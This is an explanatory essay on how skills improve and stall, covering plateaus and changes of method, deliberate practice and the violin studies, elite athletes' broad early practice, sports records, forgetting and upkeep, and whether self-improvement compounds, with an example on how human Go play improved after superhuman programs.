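Suppose someone spends ten hours each month on a new skill, then stops practising it. If every skill follows the ln(1 + h) curve, each month adds 2.4 points, so the total grows steadily. Had the person kept practising the first skill, the second month would have added 0.65 points and the third 0.39. Learning new skills can keep progress fast as long as the person values each one for itself and doesn't forget the old ones. Someone who enjoys being able to play a simple tune on many instruments may be content with this.

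A new skill restores fast progress toward a goal if it improves the part that now limits the result. A researcher who designs good experiments but writes papers that nobody can follow may gain more from a month of writing practice than from another year in the laboratory. The new skill can be ordinary, and a beginner's level may be enough. Chua also suggests asking whether learning something else first would help when one returns to the original skill. A painter stuck on portraits, for instance, might study anatomy for a few months and then go back to them.

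Learning a new skill helps little when the goal depends mainly on something else. The learner will still improve quickly at it, as beginners do, and may mistake this for progress towards the goal. The practice could be worthwhile if it led to far transfer, which is improvement on tasks very different from the one practised, but that needs separate evidence.

One way to judge how much a new skill could help is to imagine having it perfectly and estimate how much the result would change. If one step of a 60-minute task takes ten minutes, cutting that step to zero would save a sixth of the time, so no course on it can save more, however fast its students improve. The step's share of the time grows as the other steps get faster. Once they take five minutes in total, the ten-minute step is two-thirds of the work.

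## Plateaus and changes of method

Someone who types with two fingers may reach 35 words per minute and stay there through ten years of daily typing. More practice of the same kind won't help much. Learning to type with ten fingers will probably make them faster, after some weeks of typing more slowly. This is a *method shift*, a switch to a different way of doing a task.

### Telegraph operators

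Psychologists first described plateaus in people learning Morse code, in which each letter is a pattern of short and long signals. Bryan and Harter report in *Studies in the Physiology and Psychology of the Telegraphic Language* (1897) that Harter questioned 37 working operators, of whom seven were recognised experts and eight had barely enough skill to keep their jobs.

Bryan and Harter's learning curves for telegraphy students became famous. The students' sending speed rose quickly at first and then more slowly. Their receiving speed rose, stayed almost level for weeks just below the speed required for a main-line job, and then rose again.

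*Studies on the Telegraphic Language* (1899) explained the plateau by a *hierarchy of habits*. A beginner listens for single letters. With practice, the learner comes to recognize whole words by their sound, and later whole phrases. On this account, a plateau occurs when the learner has nearly reached their limit with letters, but letters still take up so much attention that none is left for learning words. Progress resumes once letters need no thought. *From perceptual to lexico‐semantic analysis*, a study of brain changes during Morse training, compares this to reading, in which children often start letter by letter and skilled readers take in a word as one visual form.

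Suppose a student needs half a second per letter and words have five letters, which gives a speed of 24 words per minute. Getting 10% faster at letters would raise the speed to about 27. If the student instead learned to recognise half of all words as units, at one second each, the speed would rise to 34 without any improvement in letter speed.

This explains why a learner gains from moving up a level, but explaining a plateau requires a further assumption. If students picked up familiar words one at a time while still improving at letters, their speed would rise smoothly. Their speed stays flat only if they can't start learning words until letters have become nearly automatic.

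Fred Keller, a psychologist who had worked on Morse training during the Second World War, doubted that the plateau existed. In *The Phantom Plateau* (1958), he argued that later studies of code learners had mostly failed to find one. Bryan and Harter's plateaus came from a handful of students, so a change in the practice material or a few discouraging weeks could have produced them. Keller's objection challenges the claim that every learner must stall before becoming an expert, but not the hierarchy of habits as an account of what experts do.

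### Breaks in individual learning curves

Data from a few students can't show whether plateaus are common, because day-to-day variation can make a smooth learning curve look broken. *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves* (Donner and Hardy, 2015) used a much larger sample of 25,280 curves from 22,460 users of Lumosity, a brain-training platform whose parent company employed Hardy. Each curve consisted of one person's first 500 scores on one of four tasks. In two tasks, players judged whether a symbol matched the one shown one or two places earlier. In the third, they identified which way the middle bird in a flock was facing, and in the fourth, they listed words that began with three given letters.

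Averaged over people, the scores on each task followed a single power law that accounted for more than 99% of the variation. Averages can hide what individuals do, so Donner and Hardy also fitted each person's scores with up to ten power laws joined end to end. Most often, two or three pieces fit best. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection*, a single power law fit best for only 14% to 22% of people, depending on the task.

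More pieces always fit better, even when the extra bends follow nothing but noise. Donner and Hardy took several precautions against this:

- They removed isolated low scores, which made up less than 2% of the data, and required every piece to cover at least 50 scores.
- They penalised each added piece for the five extra numbers it needs.
- They tested the procedure on 4,000 simulated curves for which they knew the true number of pieces. The penalty alone wrongly split 48% of the curves that really had one piece.
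- They therefore added a stricter rule. It extended each piece and the one before it to the end of the curve, ignored the five scores that the earlier piece fitted worst, and kept the later piece only if it was still worth having. Wrong splits fell to 18%, though the procedure now missed every break in 22% of the curves that had some.

If everyone improved smoothly, the procedure should have found breaks in roughly 18% of people, but it found them in about 80%. The simulation assumed that chance variation in one game is unrelated to chance variation in the next. Real players have good and bad weeks, and Kumar and colleagues found that scores on the same platform drop after time away from playing, so the true false-positive rate was probably higher than 18%.

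Joined power laws fit individual scores moderately better than a single power law, accounting for 91% of the variation rather than 86% after an estimate of measurement noise was subtracted. Joined exponentials did almost as well, so where the breaks fell mattered more than which formula described the stretches between them.

Scores dropped immediately at 78% of the breaks. Within 50 more games, the new curve overtook the continuation of the old one in over 80% of cases. A search for breaks might favour places where scores happened to dip, so Donner and Hardy ran the same search on artificial curves whose pieces they had joined in random order without any dips. The dip and the recovery remained after they subtracted the result. Later pieces also approached higher limits. In curves with more than one piece, the first typically lasted about 125 games, or two to three months.

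Donner and Hardy interpret the breaks as changes of strategy, but nobody recorded how these people played. They argue that forgetting could explain the drops but not the higher scores afterwards, and that several people sharing an account would be unlikely to produce such a regular pattern. Other changes could also explain the breaks, since a player who moved from a trackpad to a mouse might do worse for a few games and then better than before.

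### One curve for each method

Experiments that record people's methods give more direct evidence. Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter repeatedly showed people two-digit multiplication problems, such as 45 × 27, and gave them less than a second each time to choose between recalling the answer and working it out. People chose recall more often as problems were repeated.

Times for each method fall roughly as a power law of practice with that method. Among people who used each method on at least 30% of trials, two separate power laws predict the times better than a single one in every case. A single curve fits the group's average times almost perfectly, so averaging hides the change of method. People also switched methods two or three times on the average problem, so an individual's curve may not have one clean break.

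James Staszewski studied a mental calculator known as G.G., who practised multiplying in his head for more than 600 sessions. As the study planned, G.G. learned a new method after the 500th session. It placed less load on memory but applied only to problems with a two-digit multiplier, so problems with a one-digit multiplier serve as a comparison. Fitting separate curves before and after the change improves the fit for all eight types of problem that the new method covered, but adds nothing for six of the other ten. G.G. was at first slower with the new method than his earlier trend predicted. The improvements in fit were small, at most 6 percentage points, and come from one person, but the time and nature of the change are known.

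Gray and Lindstedt (2017), in *Plateaus, Dips, and Leaps*, use this pattern to find inventions. They treat a dip as a sign that someone is trying a new method, and a leap above the earlier trend as a sign that the method has worked. They reanalysed two classic studies of individual learners, then searched a third study statistically for sudden changes to pick out the periods worth examining closely. A dip alone is weak evidence of a new method, since tiredness and illness also cause dips.

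### A change of fingers

*Non-random Deviations from the Power Law of Practice* reports on a student who assembled the same small Lego model 2,325 times over 12 days, with a bonus for beating her earlier best times. Her time fell from 38.6 seconds on the first attempt to 2.83 seconds near the end.

The study counts a plateau whenever the student went more than 50 attempts without a new best time, and finds 12 of them, with an average length of 164 attempts. Some of these could be due to luck. If someone's times varied at random around a constant level, there would be an 86% chance after 300 attempts that none of the next 50 set a record. The student was still improving, which lowers that chance, but her gains by then were small. A second analysis, which estimated her underlying speed from all her times, gives better evidence that she stalled between about the 300th and 500th attempts.

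On the third day, her best times levelled off at 4.3 to 4.4 seconds, rose to 4.8 for three sessions of 15 attempts each, and then fell below 4. A detailed record of her hand movements showed that much of the gain came from one step, attaching the fourth block. Two fingers of her left hand were in the way, and she gradually switched from bending them to opening them outwards.

| Period | Attempts with fingers opened | Sessions' best times achieved that way |
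|---|---|---|
| Slump | 11% | 27% |
| Worse times | 31% | 50% |
| Breakthrough | 65% | 100% |

Even during the slump, opening her fingers produced more than its share of the best times. She was slowest while mixing the two methods. The study suggests this was because she had to refine the new movement, fit it to the movements before and after it, and suppress the old one, which had become automatic. The main action, pressing one block onto another, didn't change.

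The same paper mentions an origami study by Kimura, covering more than 10,000 foldings, in which performance often got worse after an outstanding record. This can happen without a change of method, because a record usually depends partly on luck and the next attempt is unlikely to be as lucky.

### Why people keep an inferior method

Suppose someone does a task in 60 seconds and has stopped improving. A better method takes 90 seconds on the first attempt but would eventually take 40, and each attempt closes 10% of the remaining gap to 40.

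| Attempt with the new method | Time (seconds) | Total compared with the old method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 30 seconds lost |
| 5 | 73 | 105 seconds lost |
| 10 | 59 | 126 seconds lost |
| 20 | 47 | 39 seconds lost |
| 23 | 45 | 4 seconds saved |
| 50 | 40 | 503 seconds saved |

The new method first beats the old one on the tenth attempt, but it takes 23 attempts to make up for the time lost. A person who tries it five times will see only worse results. If each attempt closed 2% of the gap instead of 10%, the new method would first be faster on the 47th attempt and would make up for the lost time on the 112th.

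Keeping the old method can therefore be sensible. Someone with only 15 more of these tasks to do would lose time by switching, and a concert pianist would be unwise to change fingering the week before a performance. The learner also can't know beforehand that the new method will reach 40 seconds. If nine out of ten promising methods turn out to be useless, and the learner loses two minutes finding that out for each, the one good method also has to make up the time lost on the others, which takes about 80 attempts.

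People who do a task often usually gain the most from switching to a better method. Yet experienced computer users often keep inefficient procedures for years. *Resolving the Paradox of the Active User* (Fu and Gray, 2004) examined three sets of data in which people preferred procedures that were demonstrably slower than the recommended ones. These tended to be general procedures that people had already practised elsewhere, and they gave immediate feedback at each step. For example, someone may delete a long passage by holding down the backspace key, because the same key works in every program and the text visibly disappears. Selecting the passage first takes more thought before anything happens on the screen.

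Fu and Gray also found that people seldom decide just once which procedure to use. They choose again at each small step, and the familiar step is usually easier at that moment. To make the calculation in the table, people would have to compare whole methods over dozens of attempts, which they may never do.

Motivation could also matter. In a simulation, Lu and colleagues assumed that people who enjoy learning move to harder tasks sooner than people who enjoy performing well. The people who enjoy learning did worse at first, because each move caused a dip in performance, but better in the long run. Because the difference in timing was assumed, the simulation illustrates the trade-off but can't show that people behave this way.

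Groups can abandon methods for poor reasons too. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes an eighth move that had become popular among professional Go players and won at a respectable rate. In 1996 the famous player Go Seigen called it poor, and professionals stopped playing it. He may have been right, but they then produced no more games that could have shown otherwise.

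### Go after superhuman programs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 361-point board, each trying to enclose more territory than the other. People have studied the game for well over a thousand years. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play its most famous move, the 37th of the second game.

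Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, measured how well professionals played before and after this. They took more than 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game, and had a later program, KataGo, choose its own best move in each position. A move's score is

100% − (win rate after the program's move − win rate after the player's move)

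If the program's estimated win rate is 55% after its own move and 52% after the player's, the player's move scores 97%. The same program evaluates every game, so scores from 1950 and 2021 are comparable.

Adjusted for differences between individual players, average move quality barely rose in 66 years, then improved sharply after superhuman programs appeared. Shin and colleagues also looked at the *novel move* in each game, the first move to produce a sequence not found in any earlier game in their collection. The table gives average quality in percentage points, relative to other moves in the earlier period.

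| | Before superhuman programs | After |
|---|---|---|
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| Other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

A gain of half a point to one point is small for a single move, but it adds up because a player makes 30 of the first 60 moves. Novel moves improved most, by 1.11 points, and players also began to leave known sequences earlier. The title's claim that novelty improved players' decisions is stronger than these figures support. After 2016, novel moves were still slightly worse than other moves, which were far more numerous and accounted for most of the improvement in a game. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused any of the gain.

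Players had apparently learned something more general than a memorised list of the program's openings. About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's choice, but when Shin and colleagues left these out, the remaining moves showed a similar improvement. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, where memorised sequences are of little use because 99% of games have reached a sequence nobody had played before by move 21. Players also replied better to opponents who had just departed from the program's preferred line.

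The timing suggests that the programs caused the improvement, but other changes in professional Go could also explain it. *Computers and chess masters* summarises two further studies. Choi and colleagues found that the quality of moves was fairly stable until a free program became available in early 2017. It rose by over half a percentage point within a year, then levelled off at a gain of about two points in less than two years. Younger players gained more. In the other study, players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new program and did not improve significantly, while their peers did. Military service may also have left the soldiers less time for Go, but this comparison is still the best evidence that access to the program mattered.

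Players may need to see why a move is better, not just that it is. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), an earlier study of Go, found that people's decisions seemed to improve when they could observe a program's reasoning. Such a program can show the continuations it considered and its estimated chance of winning after each. A player can use these to test a dozen alternatives to a habitual move in an evening, without losing a dozen tournament games. Switching to a better move therefore takes fewer of the slow attempts counted in the earlier table.

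Beheim classified 118,348 games between humans, played from 1600 to 2024, into families by their first two moves. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but the rate of change soon returned to its level before AlphaGo, and no new family of openings appeared. Programs that taught themselves without any human games favour many of the same families as professionals, so players had not been starting their games in the wrong way. Beheim's measure can't detect improvement within a family, so the results are compatible with the finding that people now choose better moves later in the opening.

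Beheim also found that openings since the Second World War were most varied in the early 1980s, when there were about half as many players as now and they formed many small communities. Variety fell as players formed a few very large communities, but the data don't show whether one change caused the other. If everyone studies the same games and adopts the same standard moves, a community may level off because few people are still trying anything else.

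### Telling a plateau from an asymptote

The asymptote for a skill depends on conditions, including the method used. A two-finger typist may have reached the asymptote for typing with two fingers but still be on a plateau in typing overall, because a different method would let them improve again. Before asking whether someone has reached a limit, it helps to specify what they would be allowed to change.

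Noise in test results makes it hard to establish that improvement has stopped. Suppose a typist's true speed rises by one word per minute each month, and single test results vary around it with a standard deviation of three words per minute. With 20 tests a month, the difference between two monthly averages has a standard error of 0.95, about as large as the gain itself. The typist would need about 72 tests a month for the gain to be twice the standard error. Over a year, the same progress adds up to 12 words per minute and is obvious.

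More data would reduce the noise, but it wouldn't show which methods the learner has yet to try. Two typists could have identical records so far, one with no better method available and the other about to take a course. Their curves will differ only after the second typist changes method. A statistician who fitted a curve to the quality of professional Go in 2015 would have had 65 years of nearly level results and would reasonably have put the asymptote at that level. The estimate may have been right for players limited to the ideas then in circulation.

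When another person or a machine performs a task better, the task itself has room for improvement. Beheim reports that no human Go player has exceeded a rating of 3,900, while a version of AlphaGo reached 5,185. Under the usual rating formula, a player at 3,900 could expect to win about one game in 1,600 against it. These ratings don't show how much of the gap a person could close. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* distinguishes knowledge that humans and machines share from knowledge that only machines have, and proposes searching the latter for ideas that could extend human abilities. Some of a program's advantage may come from such ideas, and some from calculation that no human could do in their head. Another person with similar hands and the same keyboard is a better guide than a machine to what a typist could achieve.

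A learner's own attempts can also give early signs of a better method. If the few attempts made differently account for a large share of the best results, as they did for the student with the Lego model, the usual method is probably not the best available. To notice this, the learner has to record how they made each attempt as well as how long it took. They also have to try a new method for long enough to get past the dip. In the example with the 60-second task, a learner who stopped after five attempts would have rejected a method that was a third faster.

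## How much practice still helps experts

A concert violinist who has had excellent teachers since childhood already uses nearly the best known technique, so changing how she holds the bow is unlikely to transform her playing. Another thousand hours of practice might still improve it, but psychologists disagree about how much, and about whether practice explains why some experts are better than others.

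### Deliberate practice

In 1993 the psychologists Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer introduced the term *deliberate practice*. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, a critical review, quotes their definition of it as activities "specially designed to improve the current level of performance". Lynette gives an example from tennis in *Leveling Up Or Leveling Off?*, where a coach marks the correct grip on the racket and the player stops after every swing to check her hands against the marks. A friendly game of tennis doesn't qualify as deliberate practice.

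Ericsson argues that most people stop improving far below their limits because they practise a skill only until they are good enough for their purposes, and then just use it. One volunteer in an early study could at first remember a string of seven digits. He invented ways of grouping the digits as he practised, and after more than 200 hours he could remember nearly 80.

Thorndike had made a similar claim in 1921. He thought people could write faster by hand and do better at arithmetic. In a passage that Matuschak quotes, he blamed their poor performance on having too many other things to improve, not knowing how to practise, or not caring enough.

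Ericsson and his colleagues used practice to explain differences even between experts. They asked professors at the Music Academy of West Berlin to name violin students who might become international soloists, and ten of the 14 nominees took part. The researchers compared these students with ten good violinists from the same department and ten from the music education department, which had lower entrance standards. Each student estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone for each year since taking up the violin.

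By age 18, the best students had practised for an average of 7,410 hours, the good ones for 5,301 and the future teachers for 3,420. Ericsson and his colleagues concluded that past and current practice could largely account for differences in performance. They rejected any important role for innate ability, apart from height and body size in some sports.

The best students had averaged about 10,000 hours of practice by age 20. Malcolm Gladwell's book *Outliers* turned this into a rule, which Scientific American's *Here’s how much practice you need to become the best* summarises as the idea that 10,000 hours of deliberate practice will make someone a master. But the average doesn't show that every student needed that many hours. Ericsson later gave a 95% interval of 2,894 to 11,926 hours for the best group at age 18, so some of them had probably practised less than the average good student.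 The study also can't show whether the practice or the rapid progress came first. Children who progress quickly may practise more because they enjoy it and their teachers encourage them.

### Practice and performance across fields

In a 2014 meta-analysis, Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald combined many studies to estimate how much of the variance in people's performance is associated, on average, with differences in deliberate practice. *Reproducibility in Psychological Science* gives their figures for games and professions, and *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* (Macnamara and Maitra, 2019) gives the figure for music.

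The last column of the table converts each share into the chance that, of two people picked at random, the one who practised more also performs better. The conversion assumes that both practice and performance follow bell curves.

| | Variance explained by practice | Chance that the one who practised more is better |
|---|---|---|
| Violinists in the 1993 study | 48% | 74% |
| Games | 26% | 67% |
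| Music | 23% | 66% |
| Professions | under 1% | under 54% |

Lynette suggests that practice explains more in chess and music because these fields have objective results and training methods refined over generations. The professions in the analysis included computer programming, refereeing football and selling insurance, where it is unclear what to practice. Performance in these jobs may also be harder to measure, and measurement errors would hide some of the effect of practice.

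*Reproducibility in Psychological Science* objects that the meta-analysis included school pupils, psychology freshmen and middle-aged runners, whereas Ericsson studied experts. This would matter most if practice explained more of the difference in performance among experts than among ordinary performers, but in sport it seems to explain less. A 2016 meta-analysis by Macnamara, Moreau and Hambrick found that accumulated practice distinguished better from worse athletes at club, local and state level, but not reliably at national, international and Olympic level.

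None of these percentages measures how much practice improves an individual. If every violinist in a school had practised for 8,000 hours, practice would explain none of the differences in skill between them, although none of them could have played without it. A minimum amount of practice may be necessary but not enough. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Deliberate Practice*, Campitelli and Gobet found that every chess master in a survey in Argentina had practised for at least 3,000 hours, but Campitelli had also known players who practised much less than he did and reached much higher levels.

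Chess ratings give a rough idea of how quickly returns diminish. In a sample of active rated players described in *How Much Does Self-Control Really Matter in Chess Improvement?*, a post on Chess.com, each doubling of lifetime structured practice went with about 24 more points on the standard Elo rating scale. A player rated 24 points above an opponent can expect to score about 53% against them. At that rate, gaining 24 points would take another 1,000 hours for a player with 1,000 hours of practice, but another 10,000 for a player with 10,000. The estimate compares different players at one time, so it may not predict what a particular player would gain.

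### The violin study repeated

Macnamara and Maitra repeated the violin study with 39 students in Cleveland, 13 in each group. The interviewers did not know which group a student belonged to, and the students did not know the purpose of the study. In the original study in Berlin, the researchers had told the students its purpose before interviewing them, which might have influenced their estimates.

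By age 18, the best violinists in Cleveland had practised alone for an average of 8,224 hours, the good ones for 9,844 and the less accomplished ones for 4,558. The difference between the best and the good was not statistically significant. At the time of the study, however, the best violinists reported practising 23 hours a week, significantly less than the 31 hours the good ones reported.

In Cleveland, practice explained 26% of the variance between the three groups, close to the average for music. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 3% to 44%. The Berlin figure of 48% came from a different comparison, between the two stronger groups combined and the weakest. Still, the Cleveland results contradict the 1993 paper's claim that people who had practised less could not catch up with the best, who had started earlier and kept practising as much as they could.

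The Cleveland students may also have been more expert overall. They had successfully entered an average of 8.4 competitions, compared with 1.2 in Berlin. If practice distinguishes people less well at higher levels of skill, as it seems to in sport, both studies' results could be accurate for their own students.

### What counts as deliberate practice

Ericsson replied that many of the studies in the 2014 meta-analysis had not measured deliberate practice, because no teacher had supervised most of the training. He rejected several of his own studies for the same reason, including one of expert Scrabble players, whose activities he and his co-authors had earlier described as the best match for the theory. But he had written at other times that performers could design deliberate practice themselves, and the 1993 study had counted hours of solitary practice.

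Macnamara and Maitra therefore also asked the students how much of their practice a teacher had designed. These hours explained 23% of the variance, slightly less than all hours of practice alone. The students also rated teacher-designed practice as a little less relevant to their improvement, at 9.4 out of 10 compared with 9.9. Restricting the definition to teacher-designed practice would not have reproduced the original result.

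Ericsson's broader point, that some activities can improve skill more per hour than others, has better support. *Not All Practice Is Created Equal* used Chess.com's activity records to follow 44,213 players. They spent more than 90% of their time playing games, but activities that resembled deliberate practice were associated with 3.61 times as much improvement per hour.

If that ratio reflects cause and effect, someone who plays for ten hours a week would improve about 26% faster by replacing one of those hours with study. But players who choose to study may also be more ambitious or think harder during their games, and the advantage of study may shrink for someone who already studies for most of the week. The result is stronger evidence for changing how ordinary players practise than for adding hours to a grandmaster's schedule.

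### Why a narrow range hides the effect of practice

Practice can explain little of the difference between experts even if an extra hour helps them as much as it helps anyone else. Suppose that differences in practice contribute 100 units of variance to performance in a large group, and everything else contributes 300. Practice then explains 25% of the total. Elite performers have nearly all practised a lot, so their hours might vary only half as widely. If each hour still has the same benefit, the variance from practice falls to a quarter, or 25 units. If everything else still contributes 300, practice now explains less than 8% of the total.

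The same applies to ability. Height helps in basketball, but it may predict little among professionals if teams have already turned away nearly everyone who is short. Ericsson argued that studies of the general population cannot support conclusions about how experts develop. *It might happen in the very beginning* replies that researchers need to study novices too, partly because experts may vary too little in intelligence for its effect to be detectable.

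A sample can also be too narrow because it leaves out the very best performers. *Right-Tail Range Restriction* argues that this often hides links between experts' traits and their skill, and gives two examples where the links appear once those performers are included. A weak correlation among experts is therefore poor evidence that either talent or practice doesn't matter.

### World-class performers and those just below

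*Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth et al., 2025) compares the very best performers with people just below them. The review, published in *Science* with Macnamara and Hambrick among the co-authors, covers 34,839 adult top performers, including Olympic champions, Nobel laureates, chess players and composers.

World-class athletes had practised their main sport less than national-class athletes had, and other sports more. On average, they had practised two other sports for nine years during childhood and adolescence. They had also started their main sport later and taken longer to reach their first championships. Among junior athletes, the better ones had started their main sport earlier, practised it more and other sports less, and reached their first championships sooner.

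Güllich and colleagues found similar patterns in science and opera. Nobel laureates had more experience in other disciplines and professions than scientists who had won only national awards, and were less likely to have held a scholarship as students. Among 911 operas by 59 composers, the more successful ones tended to be by composers who had written more works across all genres but fewer operas in the same genre. The average differences in breadth of practice and early progress were between about 0.4 and 0.6 standard deviations. With a difference of 0.5, a randomly chosen world-class performer would have a broader background than a randomly chosen less accomplished performer about 64% of the time.

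The chess evidence is much thinner, comparing 15 players who had ranked in the world's top three with nine who had ranked fourth to tenth. The top-three group was 48 Elo points stronger at its peak but had been 62 points weaker at age 14. The players turned 14 in different decades, so changes in junior chess could account for some of the gap at that age.

Güllich and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Children who try several fields are more likely to find one that suits them, varied practice may make them better learners, and less intense early training may protect them from injury and burnout. The evidence does not show which of these explanations are right, and nobody assigned children to specialise or not. Diminishing returns may also contribute. If a 20th weekly hour of swimming adds little, a young swimmer can spend it on gymnastics without losing much progress.

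In the review, only about one in eight athletes who competed internationally as juniors or seniors did so at both stages. Early success is still a good sign. Although only 18% of international juniors reach that level as seniors, Güllich and colleagues estimate that they are 49 times as likely to do so as other young athletes.

Early success can predict a top career and still be less common among the very best. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 of 100,000 young athletes are early stars.

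| | Early stars | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Number of young athletes | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Reach national class only | 200 | 990 |
| Reach world class | 10 | 99 |

Early stars are ten times as likely as other people to reach world class, yet they make up 17% of the national-class adults and only 9% of the world-class ones. Someone who studied only the adults might conclude that early success holds people back.

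Critics argue that such selection could explain the review's findings. Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025) quotes Michel Nivard, who calls the negative link among elites a "mechanical consequence of selection". An athlete who reached the top without an early lead must have had other strengths to make up for it, so studying only those who succeeded distorts the relationship between early and later performance. *Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a preprint, reports that selection alone can weaken or reverse such relationships in simulations and in long-term data from chess and athletics.

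In reply to a related objection, Güllich and colleagues argue that a narrow range of performance could not produce a negative correlation, or make predictors point in opposite directions for juniors and adults. They are right about the simple narrowing in the previous example, which weakens a correlation without reversing it. Choosing people by their adult results would not reverse it either if adult performance were just the sum of early performance and later gains, and the two were independent and normally distributed. Choosing them this way could reverse it if a few people made enormous later gains, or if the sample also admitted people because of their early success. In the preprint, the result depends heavily on who remains in the sample and how narrowly researchers define the elite.

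The review is therefore stronger evidence against picking future champions only from the best children than for cutting anyone's training. To find out whether broader practice produces better adult performers, researchers would need to follow a wide range of children, including those who never become elite.

### Physical limits and sports records

Some limits depend on the body, such as reaction time in sprinting. Under the rules, any start within 0.1 seconds of the gun is a false start. When Usain Bolt ran 100 metres in 9.58 seconds in 2009, he took 0.146 seconds to react. Even with more practice, a faster legal reaction could have saved him less than 0.05 seconds.

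Records in mature events often move slowly. Jim Hines ran 100 metres in 9.95 seconds in 1968. Over the next 41 years the record fell by less than 4%, to Usain Bolt's time in 2009, and nobody broke it in the 16 years after that. In the long jump, Mike Powell's 8.95 metres in 1991 beat Bob Beamon's 1968 jump by only five centimetres.

A record can stand for decades without being close to a physical limit. If each year's best performance were an independent draw from the same distribution, as in the search for better methods, the hundredth year would have only a 1% chance of producing a record. The evidence for a limit would be better if the results of many top athletes clustered just short of the record and had stopped improving.

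Changes in equipment can also make a forecast wrong. Cornelius Warmerdam set a pole-vault record of 4.77 metres in 1942 with a bamboo pole, and by 1960 the record had risen by only three centimetres. A curve fitted to those years would have levelled off not far above 4.80 metres. Vaulters then adopted flexible fibreglass poles, which store energy from the run-up and return it as they straighten, and by 1964 the record was 5.28 metres. Armand Duplantis cleared 6.30 metres in 2025.

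Swimming records show how changes in equipment can mislead forecasts of improvement. At the 2009 world championships in Rome, swimmers in full-body suits made partly or wholly of polyurethane set 43 world records, and the sport's governing body banned such suits from 2010. A forecast based on records through 2007 would have missed the sudden improvement, while one based on 2008 and 2009 would have predicted that it would continue. In the men's 400 metres freestyle, the 2009 record of 3:40.07 lasted until 2025, when Lukas Märtens beat it by 0.11 seconds.

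Training can also raise the standard of a whole field. Ericsson credited better techniques and training methods with raising standards in running, swimming and piano over the past century. Lynette describes a similar rise in chess, where four successive generations each chose the best move more often than the one before. Each player improved and then declined, usually after about 35 or 40, but later generations improved faster when young.

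### Forgetting and upkeep

A learner can also stop improving because new learning only replaces what they forget. In the version of Novikov's model that includes forgetting, the level settles at w/(w + u), however long practice lasts. With a learning rate w of 0.3 and a forgetting rate u of 0.1, that level is 75%, where the average gain from an encounter (0.3 × 25%) equals the average loss (0.1 × 75%). A beginner's chance of having mastered the situation is 30% after one encounter, 48% after two, 69% after five and just under 75% after ten. Someone who started at 100% would fall towards the same level.

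In this model, people forget only when a situation comes up, as when a confusing case makes a doctor doubt a rule she had right. Practising more often gets the learner to the 75% limit sooner but doesn't raise it. Ordinary forgetting also happens between encounters, and in that case practising more often does raise the limit. Suppose a learner has a 5% chance of forgetting a situation in each week without practice, and a 30% chance of relearning a forgotten situation in each practice session.

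| Time between practice sessions | Chance of knowing the situation at the next session, in the long run |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 85% |
| 4 weeks | 57% |
| 12 weeks | 26% |
| 1 year | 2% |

Rare situations are therefore hard for experts as well as for beginners, because there is more time to forget them in between.

Lynette recounts a similar argument by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. He was trying to explain why trainee doctors' test scores barely rose after their third year, even though they were still studying as much as before and scoring far below the maximum. Suppose a doctor sees five diseases about once a week, another five once a month and another five once a year. A doctor who forgets anything she hasn't seen for a week will know five diseases, and one who can remember for a year will know all 15.

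Keeping up old skills can slow the learning of new ones long before it stops it altogether. Suppose a music student practices ten hours a week, and each piece takes an hour to learn and then 0.01 hours a week to keep ready to perform. With 100 pieces, upkeep takes one hour a week and leaves nine for new music. With 500 pieces it takes half of the practice time, and with 1,000 it takes all of it. The number of pieces therefore grows more and more slowly toward 1,000, with the remaining gap shrinking exponentially, even though each new piece is as easy to learn as the first. Better-spaced reviews would raise the limit by reducing the upkeep each piece needs.

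Doctors' results show how little long experience can add. In a review that Lynette cites, 32 of 62 evaluations found that doctors with more years in practice did worse on every outcome measured, and only one found that they did better on every outcome. In a study of elderly hospital patients in the United States, 10.8% of those treated by doctors under 40 died within 30 days, compared with 12.1% of those treated by doctors aged 60 or over. Older doctors may have forgotten what they once knew, trained before newer treatments existed, or aged in ways that affect their work.

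Practice seems to help people keep a skill as well as gain it. Neuroscience News' *Researchers investigate how important intelligence and practice are in chess* describes a study that followed chess players throughout their careers and found that both practice and intelligence helped them acquire and retain their skill.

People can perform poorly after a break without having lost the skill. Kumar and colleagues found that Lumosity players recovered quickly, so a test taken right after a long break would have greatly overstated how much they had to relearn. Someone returning to the piano after a year should play for a few days before judging how much they have forgotten. Surgeons and pilots can't use their first real operation or flight as a warm-up, so they need to refresh their skills beforehand, even if those skills would come back quickly.

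## Whether self-improvement compounds in people

Some skills make further learning easier. A child who reads well can learn history from books, and a programmer can write software to drill herself in French vocabulary. But for Clear's claim that improving 1% a day makes someone 37 times better in a year to hold, the help from each gain would also have to outweigh everything that slows learning down.

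### A growth equation

One equation covers a range of possibilities:

dS/dt = k·S^r

S is a person's ability, t is time in days, and dS/dt is how fast ability grows. The exponent r determines how present ability affects further gain. If r = 1, someone twice as able gains twice as much per day. If r = 0, ability does not affect the daily gain, and if r = −1, someone twice as able gains half as much. The number k is the daily gain at the start, when S = 1.

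The table gives S for four learners who all start at 1 and improve at a rate of 1% a day (k = 0.01).

| r | After 30 days | After 1 year | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 38 | 7 quadrillion |
| 0.5 | 1.32 | 8.0 | 371 |
| 0 | 1.30 | 4.7 | 38 |
| −1 | 1.26 | 2.9 | 8.6 |

All four learners start at the same rate, so the difference between improving 38-fold in a year and improving threefold is due only to r. After a month, the best learner is less than 7% ahead of the worst, a gap that an ordinary test might not detect. The learner with r = 0 needs about ten years to reach the level that the learner with r = 1 reaches in one.

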